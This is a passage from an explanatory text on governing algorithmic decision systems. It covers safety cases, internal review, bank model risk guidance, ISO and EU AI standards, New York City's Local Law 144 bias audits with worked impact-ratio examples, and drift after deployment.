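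Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised a similar concern about safety cases for the most advanced models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, report his view that these safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk, provided that the work starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. They blame the problem on cases written just before release, in which developers argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and that tests are only part of the argument for their safety.

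This is a good account of how to write a safety case, but it doesn't fully answer Leveson's concern about how people behave when their project depends on approval. A team can go through every stage from design to retirement while looking only for evidence that the system is safe. Nimrod is a single example, so it doesn't show how often that happens. Better evidence is scarce, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted safety cases because they seemed sensible, without conclusive proof that they work. Both sides also have a stake in the outcome. Leveson created the main alternative, and Ibrahim Habli, who works on safety cases at York, helped write both the BIG paper and the reply to Greenblatt.

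A team can use the two methods together, first using STPA to look for ways the system could cause harm, then writing a safety case that must address each one. Someone outside the project should write the list of defeaters and have enough time to test them. On the hospital ward, that person might ask when the 200 alerts arrived, spend a few nights watching how physicians respond, and compare treatment times for infants the software never flagged.

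## Internal review, sign-off and lifecycle standards

A safety case needs a reviewer with the power to reject it, and organisations provide one through internal review. They keep a list of their systems, have people outside each project question the evidence, and record who approved what and on what conditions. Banks have done this with statistical models for years, and published standards now describe how other organisations can do it with AI.

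### The steps of a review

A full review has seven steps. Each produces a document, and each can turn into paperwork that protects nobody.

| Step | Document | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|
| List the organisation's systems | Inventory | Departments decide for themselves what counts as AI and leave the rest out |
| Name an owner | Signed appointment with duties | The owner has no budget and no say over the staff who use the system |
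| Collect the evidence | File of error counts, group comparisons, hazard analysis and safety case | The file contains only the supplier's figures, or results for an earlier version |
| Have people outside the project challenge it | List of objections, with the owner's answers | Reviewers get the file a week before launch, when a refusal would embarrass everyone |
| Decide | Signed decision with conditions | The conditions have no numbers or dates, so nobody can tell whether the owner has met them |
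| Give someone the authority to stop the system | Procedure stating who can stop it, on what grounds, and what staff do instead | Staff have no other way to do the work, so nobody dares to stop it |
| Set the next review | Expiry date for the approval | The date passes and the system keeps running |

The hospital ward in the earlier safety case shows what a useful decision looks like. Suppose a reviewer finds that all 200 alerts in the pilot came during the day. The hospital's committee could write "approved, subject to ongoing monitoring", which commits nobody to anything. Or it could set these conditions:

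- The ward may use the alert from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. for six months, after which the approval lapses unless the committee renews it.
- Before using the alert at night, the ward must run a night pilot in which staff examine at least 190 of 200 flagged infants within 30 minutes.
- The senior physician on duty may switch the alert off at any time, and must do so if the hospital changes its monitors, until someone has rechecked the scores.
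- While the alert is off, nurses return to the observation schedule they used before.

The expiry date matters because a forgotten system then loses its approval, whereas with an ordinary review date it would stay in use. Caution can also do harm. If the alert works at night, each month without it means later treatment for some infants. The second condition limits that harm by setting out for the ward exactly what evidence would change the decision.

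### New York City's inventory

Reviewers can't examine a system they don't know about, so the other steps depend on the inventory. A 2023 audit by New York State's comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, looked at how New York City keeps track of its AI. It covered a sample of agencies, including the police and the education, child welfare and buildings departments. Buildings officials said they had no AI policies because they didn't use AI, according to The Forum, a local newspaper. Yet the department let the inspectors who check the facades of tall buildings use AI tools to find defects, and did not require them to report it.

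A follow-up audit on 27 August 2026 found that the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had only partly implemented each of the three recommendations from 2023. Smart Cities Dive reports that the office had not yet written requirements for approving AI tools, set up procedures for checking data quality, or arranged to monitor accuracy and bias. City agencies still disagreed about what counts as AI.

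The auditors also found that the city had no complete inventory of tools and relied on agencies to report their own, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Some risk assessments were voluntary. The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That doesn't contradict the auditors, because a record list can still be incomplete.

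An auditor can estimate how many tools are missing from the agencies' list by independently making a second list. Suppose agencies report 100 tools, and a search of purchasing records finds 60, of which 30 are on the agencies' list. The agencies seem to have reported about half of their tools, which suggests a total of around 200. The true total is probably higher, because agencies are more likely to report tools they formally purchased. Purchasing records would also miss free software and any tools that outside inspectors bring with them.

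New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation both builds and oversees AI tools, so someone else needs to review its products. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* found that the office's chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. City law now requires a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will evaluate the risks of agencies' tools and create a process for public complaints. The law set a deadline of June 2026, but when Route Fifty reported on it, the city had announced little beyond funding for six positions.

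### How banks challenge their models

Banks use models to approve loans, value investments and decide how much capital to hold. In April 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), set out how to manage the risks of these models in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. The guidance applies to models a bank buys as well as those it builds.

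Its main principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They need incentives, competence and influence. Some members of Amsterdam's Participation Council received benefits, which gave the council a strong incentive to find problems with the city's welfare model, but the council lacked the influence to stop the pilot.

Under SR 11-7, the people who validate a model should generally have no part in building or using it and no stake in whether it is found valid. A bank can support their independence by basing their pay on the quality of their reviews. They also need the authority to take problems to senior managers. The regulators suggest judging validators' influence by results, such as changes the bank made to models after validation. A committee that approved 50 systems in a row without changing any would show little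 sign of such influence.

Validation consists of examining the model's design and assumptions, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 60 of 2,000 borrowers (3%) will default. If the prediction is right and defaults are independent, there is a 95% chance that between about 45 and 75 borrowers will default. If 90 default, validators need to find out why. The model may have left out something important, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once, in which case the defaults were not independent and the range was too narrow.

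Under SR 11-7, if validators find significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should not use the model until it has fixed them, or should use it only under very tight constraints. If the problems are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. The bank should review every model at least once a year. It should also track how often staff overrule a model, because if these overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

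The regulators warn against relying on a model's users to find its faults. Managers are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and they may think a model is safe because its results look good for the bank. A welfare office has the same problem if its managers see the money saved by stopping payments but not the claimants who were entitled to those payments.

SR 11-7 is mainly about losses to the bank, such as bad loans or a damaged reputation. A credit model that wrongly turns away one group of applicants may do little visible damage to the bank, which never finds out that they would have repaid. Validators using this approach in a hospital or welfare office would also have to count harm to the people affected.

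### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, SR 26-2. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on SR 11-7, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The table compares SR 11-7 with the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

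| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that use theory to turn data into estimates | Only complex methods of this kind; not simple arithmetic or most rule-based software |
| Risk | Adverse consequences of wrong or misused outputs | Adverse financial consequences |
| Validators | Generally people with no role in building or using the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure, though challengers still need enough independence to be objective |
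| Reviews | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Severe faults | Reject the model | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge and still calls for banks to validate most models before first use. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

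The argument for the change is reasonable, since banks face different risks and a yearly review of a trivial model takes up time that validators could spend on a dangerous one. But the new principles are harder to check. A manager can easily see whether a review took place this year but may struggle to tell whether it was rigorous enough. An organisation outside banking that wants a template for its own procedure would therefore do better to start from the 2011 version and relax the rules for minor systems.

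SR 26-2 does not cover a language model used to assess loan applications, so a bank that uses one has to work out suitable controls itself. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin on the change, announced a forthcoming request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

### What a certificate shows

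Standards for AI fall into two groups. Process standards describe how an organisation should work, for example by requiring it to assess risks before launch. Product standards describe how a system should behave, for example by setting the largest share of cases it may miss.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a process standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to control its AI work. The organisation must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements.

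ISO/IEC 5338, also from 2023, describes the work needed at each stage of an AI system's life. It adapts older standards for software and systems engineering and adds processes specific to AI, such as preparing data and continuing to validate a model after launch. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on when to do an impact assessment, whom to consider and what to record. It contains only recommendations, so an organisation can follow it but cannot be certified against it.

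A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that auditors found the required management system in the parts of the organisation they examined, not that any particular model is accurate or fair. A certified welfare department could find that its model wrongly flags 44% of blameless applicants in one group and 26% in another, discuss the gap, record a decision to accept it, and still keep its certificate. A buyer should therefore ask which products and offices a certificate covers, and ask for the error counts.

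The certificate still has some value, because an organisation with no owner for its model, no record of changes and no procedure for complaints is unlikely to notice when something goes wrong. An auditor can check for all three in any industry, whereas an acceptable error rate depends on what the system is used for.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a general AI standard can require a developer to test how well a model handles unusual cases, but can't set one pass mark for every field, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose a general standard that would define the tests and the evidence, and a separate standard for each sector that would set the limits. A standard for hospital triage might set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for a stated range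 of base rates, and require calibrated probabilities in every demographic group.

Even the testing layer is hard to write. Two laboratories may get different results from the same model, because many models give different answers to the same input and developers update them often. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories should aim to reproduce a model's measured properties, such as its error rate, rather than its exact outputs. Testers would measure the error rate under fixed settings, then vary the conditions in controlled ways and report how much the rate changes. An assessor could then check whether the error rate stays within the sector's limit across those conditions.

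When two layers of requirements apply, a developer has to meet both, and two regulators may each assume that the other is checking a particular control. UL 4600, the standard for driverless vehicles, avoids some of these problems by covering one kind of product.

### The European standards

Under the EU AI Act, if a developer follows a standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*.

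The Commission decided against using ISO/IEC 42001 because its aims and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires. It asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for a new standard. The result, EN 18286, covers developers' governance, documentation and control of a system over its life, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October through a Commission decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert.

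Several other standards are still drafts. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is planned for publication on 30 March 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. The German standards body DIN (2026) closed its public consultation on the draft on 11 November. The draft on logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), went out for comment in May. Lithuania's consultation on the cybersecurity draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), ended in July.

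The duties for listed high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, about eight months after the planned date for the risk management standard. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. If the risk management standard takes as long, developers will have only about five months to adapt between its citation and the start of their duties.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. Drafters will address consultation comments only in the next version, so a patients' group could point out a real flaw and still see it in the published standard. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)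 reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho also raised concerns about openness with the Commission on 27 November.

As a process standard, the risk management draft requires the developer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. One lender might allow a gap of 2 percentage points in false positive rates between groups and another might allow 10, and both could meet the requirement if they justified their choice. The developer would still have to set a limit in advance, which Amsterdam did not do for its welfare model.

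EN 18286 and the risk management draft are both for developers. A hospital that buys a sepsis alert can ask whether its supplier follows them, but it needs its own review to find out whether its night staff can respond in time.

### Evidence that review changes results

Supporters of review boards and certificates assume, plausibly, that a better process leads to better decisions, but evidence for this is hard to find in the literature on AI evaluation. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that most existing approaches to evaluating AI lack empirical evidence that they are usable and effective. Their method for outside assurance examines both an organisation's process and its system's results, but they don't claim to show that the process causes the results. They say showing this would take long-term studies across several fields.

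The evidence from practice doesn't fill the gap. DiNapoli's auditors judged New York's procedures, so their findings can't show how many wrong decisions better procedures would have prevented. The bank regulators based both versions of their guidance on supervisory experience and knowledge of the industry. That experience has some value because examiners see many banks, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of similar banks with and without strict validation.

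Simple comparisons could also mislead. Certified companies might have fewer incidents because careful companies are more likely to seek certification. Organisations with strict review boards might report more incidents simply because they are better at finding them.

A large public body could run a fairer test. Suppose it has 40 low-risk systems waiting for review and only enough reviewers for half of them this year. It could choose the first 20 by lot, then have one outside team count errors in all 40 systems six months later. With so few systems, only a large difference between the reviewed and unreviewed groups would show up clearly, but several agencies could pool their results.

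Until someone does this, an organisation can at least check whether its reviewers have any effect. For each system, it can record what the reviewers asked for, what the owner changed, and the error counts on the same test cases before review and afterwards. If the reviewers asked for a higher threshold and false alarms fell by a third with few extra missed cases, the review probably helped. If two years of records show no refusals, no conditions and no changes, the organisation should ask an outsider to re-examine a few approved systems, because the reviewers may be missing problems or may lack the power to act on them.

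## Independent audits

An internal reviewer works for the organisation that wants the system, so outsiders have good reason to discount the reviewer's approval. Independent audits exist to solve this problem. An auditor evaluates a system against stated criteria and reports the findings to someone who can act on them. Much of the evidence about compulsory AI audits comes from a New York City law that began requiring yearly audits of hiring software in July 2023.

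### Types of audit

A buyer who hears that a system has passed an audit should ask who did it, what criteria and method they used, and when. The auditor may have been the organisation's own audit department, a firm it paid, a regulator, or outsiders with no contract, like the journalists who analysed Amsterdam's Smart Check. The criteria matter because an auditor who only compares selection rates for men and women will not find out whether the people a hiring tool selects do the job well. The method matters because a model may behave differently in a test from how its developer describes it. Timing matters because an audit before launch can stop a system from being used, but one a year later can only limit the damage.

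Some researchers use "assurance" for a broader kind of evaluation than an audit. Kim and colleagues explain that in accounting, an audit checks a company's statements against what it did, while assurance also examines how the company produced those statements. They make the same distinction for AI, where an audit examines a system's results, usually after launch, to find where it breaks the rules. Assurance also covers the process behind the results, continues throughout the lifecycle and aims to help the organisation improve. Other researchers call both kinds of evaluation audits.

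### Levels of access

What auditors can find depends on what the organisation lets them see.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only ("black-box") | Submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail; compare results between groups | Rules that rarely apply; how the model reached a result |
| The model's internals ("white-box") | See which inputs the model uses; test its parts separately | How much weight recruiters give the score; why the developer chose to predict that outcome |
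| Documents and staff | Learn who set the threshold, what earlier tests found and what happens when a recruiter disagrees | Whether the model behaves as people say it does |

Rare rules are hard to find without access to a system's internals. Suppose a hiring tool rejects everyone who once worked for a particular bankrupt firm, which affects 1 in 1,000 applicants. An auditor who submits 1,000 randomly chosen applications has a 37% chance of never triggering the rule. An auditor who could read the code might find it in an afternoon. If the tool were a large neural network that had learned the rule from data, inspecting its internals might not reveal the rule, but the auditor could at least test parts of the network separately.

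Companies often treat their models as trade secrets. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise that other researchers have proposed, in which the company lets auditors run any test they like over an online connection without showing them the model. New York's law sets no minimum level of access, and the audits the paper reviews seldom reported what access the auditor had.

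Even with full access, an auditor usually can't count the good candidates a hiring tool rejected, because nobody finds out how they would have done in the job. The same problem arises with refused loans.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers and employment agencies choose whom to hire or promote. They may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates they use the tool. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

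The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The main measure is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

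US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". In this example, the women's ratio is exactly 0.8. If one fewer woman had advanced, it would have been 0.78, although with groups this small a gap of 50 to 39 could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 people in each group, a ratio of 0.9 would satisfy the rule even though chance could hardly explain the gap.

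Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditing firms. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public list. Some employers and auditors also erased old reports by posting new ones at the same web address.

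The researchers found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track job applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not measure how many companies are breaking it.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Some companies still made sweeping claims about their results. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit apparently left out the number of applicants in each group.

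Many of the ratios are weak evidence of how a particular employer treats applicants. The law lets auditors use invented "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. These results don't measure the tool's effect on real job applicants.

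Real data can also mislead, because the law allows auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.5, while the others select 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. Together they select 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women, so every employer in the pool, including the first, can publish a ratio of 0.95.

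Gerchick and colleagues noticed reports from different employers that shared many identical figures. Several of these, including ones posted by JetBlue and Pfizer, covered tools from the hiring software company HireVue. They could not establish the cause, but a plausible explanation is that the reports pooled data from several employers. Readers often can't tell how much of the data in such a report came from the employer that posted it.

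For tools that give scores, an impact ratio calculated at the median score can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow bell curves with an average of 50 points, but the standard deviation is 12 points for men and 10 for women. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But an employer that interviews only people who score above 65 will interview 10.6% of the men and 6.7% of the women, for a ratio of 0.63. An auditor can avoid this problem by calculating the ratio at the threshold the employer uses.

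### When applicants' sex or race is missing

Applicants often don't state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The law requires an audit to report how many people it left out, but not how they fared.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far each group's selection rate could move. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were successful, and another *x* applicants have unknown details, its true selection rate lies between

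s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

If all the unknown applicants are counted as members of the group, its selection rate is lowest when none of them advanced and highest when all of them did. Dividing these two limits by the rate of the most-selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose 100 men, 100 women and 200 people who did not state their sex apply for a job. If 50 of the men and 45 of the women advance, the impact ratio is 0.9. The formula gives a selection rate for women between 15% and 82%. With the men's rate held at 50%, the ratio could be between 0.30 and 1.63.

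These limits are extreme, but a milder assumption can also reverse the result. Suppose the unknown applicants are 100 men and 100 women, and the employer knows that 80 of them advanced.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who stated their sex | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Everyone, if 40 unknown men and 40 unknown women advanced | 90 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 0.94 |
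| Everyone, if 50 unknown men and 30 unknown women advanced | 100 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 0.75 |

The published ratio would be 0.90 in both cases, but in the second case the tool's actual ratio would be below the four-fifths threshold. Women who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their sex, so an auditor can't assume that applicants who stated their sex resemble those who didn't.

Under the most extreme assumption, that the missing applicants all belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues concede that this assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, but a reader still can't rely on those ratios. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter rules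 on hiring software, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the calculation.

### Null compliance

Most employers post no audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. This evidence does not show that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law.

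The law applies only when a tool replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors therefore needs no audit, even if another company needs one for the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool falls under the law.

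An employer may have posted no report because it does not use such a tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, is waiting for an auditor, or has results it prefers to hide. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this limit on public knowledge, since outsiders can confirm that some employers comply but cannot show that any particular employer does not.

Employers have an incentive to disclose little. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could help someone who sues for discrimination, and no federal rule protects employers that publish their results. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. The city could remove much of the uncertainty by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, why. This would give a regulator specific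 claims to check, though it would not prove them true.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to build that expertise. She promised to continue an "education-first approach".

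In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. State auditors looked at the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding what counted as a violation.

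If all 17 were real violations and the city's one finding was among them, the department caught about 6%. The true share may never be known, because the department declined to fully investigate all of the state's findings. All 32 companies had posted audits, so the comparison leaves out employers that posted none.

The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools during the period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). This small number, which the department cited in its testimony, is weak evidence that employers comply, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. People who wanted to complain also had trouble reaching the right office. When state auditors tested the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

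Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state auditors concluded the department could have looked for violations on its own initiative but rarely did. *Null Compliance* had described the law as giving the department no such power. The department accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to research why complaints were so rare. It said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells bias audits under this law and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

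Enforcement may change under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, who took over the department in January 2026. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) described new cases about delivery workers' pay and employment agencies' fees, but none about hiring software. By November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) counted algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, which might supply some of the expertise it lacked. Tougher enforcement in general does not establish that the department now reads bias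 audits more carefully. The simplest way to find out would be for state auditors to repeat their comparison.

### The Carnegie Mellon method

An auditor can satisfy Local Law 144 with a table of ratios. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a much broader method for outside experts to use at several points in a system's life.

The assessor starts by identifying the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of the affected communities. Deployers here are the staff who fit the system into existing work, not the whole organisation. A responsibility matrix sets out how involved each role should be at each stage, which helps the assessor decide whom to ask about what. The assessor then interviews these people and collects the data, code, models and documents.

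Next, the assessor compares the evidence with a maturity matrix, a grid of good practices for every stage from choosing the purpose to monitoring. Each practice gets one grade for process and another for outcome, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, one practice concerns whether the system suits the way people already work. A team gets the lowest process grade if it never considered how staff do the task today, and the lowest outcome grade if the existing method is better in every relevant respect. A team that plans carefully can therefore earn a high process grade but a low outcome grade if the system turns out badly.

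The final report recommends improvements, based on what the matrix requires for the next grade up, and gives the whole system one of four ratings. The top three are for systems that fall short of baseline expectations, meet them, or meet best practice. The fourth means the assessor did not have enough access to judge. This option is valuable because auditors in New York published impact ratios, and sometimes a "pass", even when they lacked details for most of the applicants.

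Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. At a large private company, they interviewed four employees about an abandoned tool for tagging business documents. Managers had wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and the designer said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a model, still in testing, to help allocate housing assistance. One of the intended users had wanted to know how the model would affect people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the model, and staff turnover had left gaps in what anyone knew about it.

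An error count would have missed these problems, so the interviews were worth doing. But the trials tested only part of the method. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so they had little direct evidence for the outcome grades. They also ran both trials themselves, and used interviews from the first trial to design the matrix they then applied to that same trial. Nobody checked whether the organisations fixed anything, or compared the method with an ordinary internal review. No one who needed housing took part, and an employee who worked with people in that position thought they might not understand the questions at all.

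The other evidence comes from interviews with six experts in auditing and governance. Three had worked for large financial companies, two were lawyers at a car manufacturer and one was at a non-profit organisation. After watching a ten-minute presentation, most thought the method was comprehensive and usable, though one thought it was too general and another said it suited general-purpose AI less well. Their opinions are a reasonable check for obvious gaps, but none of them had used the method on a real system.

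Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and don't claim that it shows the method works. Part of their funding came through a university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC, which could profit if companies started to buy AI assurance. That is a reason for people with no stake in the method to test it, ideally on systems whose faults the organisers know but the assessors don't.

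### Auditors paid by the audited

Under Local Law 144, the auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result. Yet the employer usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee, and an auditor known for harsh reports may find less work. Gerchick and colleagues found one firm that told its clients whether their tools had "passed" various standards, but no published audit in which that firm had failed a client. The firm may be lenient, or employers whose tools failed may have stopped using them or kept the reports to themselves.

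Employers can also shop for a favourable audit even when every auditor is honest. The ratio depends on defensible choices auditors make about which months to include, whose data to pool and how to treat missing details. If a tool has a 30% chance of getting a ratio above 0.8 from any one auditor, an employer willing to hire up to three has a 66% chance of getting at least one such result (1 − 0.7³). The law requires the employer to post its most recent audit, so it can stop as soon as it gets a ratio it likes.

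A regulator could prevent this by requiring employers to register each audit before it starts and publish the result whatever it is. It could also assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund to which all employers contribute. Gerchick and colleagues suggest licensing auditors and rewarding people who find bias, as software companies do for people who report security flaws. These measures would make an auditor's next contract depend less on a favorable result, though a licensed auditor can still be careless.

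Independent auditors can also have less access. Journalists and academics with no contract can publish what they like, but the organisation can refuse to show them anything. A paid auditor can negotiate for access to the model, the records and staff, but has an incentive to keep the client happy. Voluntary schemes are unlikely to solve this. One of the six experts could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. A law guaranteeing access for auditors the organisation did not choose would address both problems.

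Starting in 2028, a new Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will not cover the employers and hospitals that use these models, so a good result for a developer will not show that a hiring tool built on its model treats applicants fairly.

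### Whose goal the audit accepts

An independent auditor with full access may still never ask whether the system should exist. Local Law 144 requires a comparison of selection rates, but the auditor does not have to check whether the tool finds good workers or whether it is reasonable to judge people by what it measures. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would do very well, with impact ratios close to 1. Some of Smart Check's opponents had a similar objection to profiling welfare applicants, and equal error rates would not have answered it.

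Auditors have good reason to keep to stated criteria. Another auditor can recalculate a selection rate, but whether a city should profile people who need welfare is a political question, which auditors are not elected to decide. If they ruled on such questions, their findings would depend on their politics, and organisations would choose auditors whose views suited them.

The criteria can still require evidence about the goal. An auditor can report who chose it, whether the system achieves it better than the old method, what the affected people said and how the organisation responded. The Carnegie Mellon method does some of this, since its first stage covers whether using AI would be better than the status quo. But one of the experts praised it for judging systems against the organisation's own goals, which is what the objection is about. If a housing agency's main goal were to close files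 quickly, an assessor might rate its model highly unless they also interviewed the people whose files were closed. An auditor who hears such objections should report them to a body that can change the goal, such as a city council, as well as to the managers who set it.

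## Monitoring and changes after deployment

An audit describes a decision system as it was when the auditor examined it. Even if nobody changes the model afterwards, it can perform worse because the data, or the relation between inputs and outcomes, changes over time. This change, called drift, makes earlier test results unreliable.

### Why a tested system stops working

Sometimes only the inputs change. If a hospital opens a cancer ward, its deterioration alert will score more very ill patients. P(X), the distribution of patient facts X, has changed, while P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y given those facts, has not. The model's probabilities may still be right for each patient, but nurses who could handle 20 alerts a day may now get 40.

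A change in P(Y | X) does more damage because it makes the model's predicted probabilities wrong. In a recession, a lender's applicants may have the same incomes and debts as last year's but be twice as likely to default. The lender couldn't detect this by comparing this year's applications with last year's, and would find out only when borrowers stopped paying.

Staff also adapt to the system. Nurses who have seen many false alarms respond more slowly to later alarms. A caseworker may notice that filling in an optional field keeps a claim below the threshold, and start filling it in to spare honest claimants a delay. The field then no longer means what it did in the training records.

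### When a correct warning looks false

A system can also change the data by working as intended. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients would have an emergency if nobody intervened. An alert flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100. The table shows what the hospital's records would contain, depending on how many of the 60 emergencies staff prevent.

| | None prevented | Half prevented | Five-sixths prevented |
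|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies after an alert | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Emergencies without an alert | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 7% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 20% |

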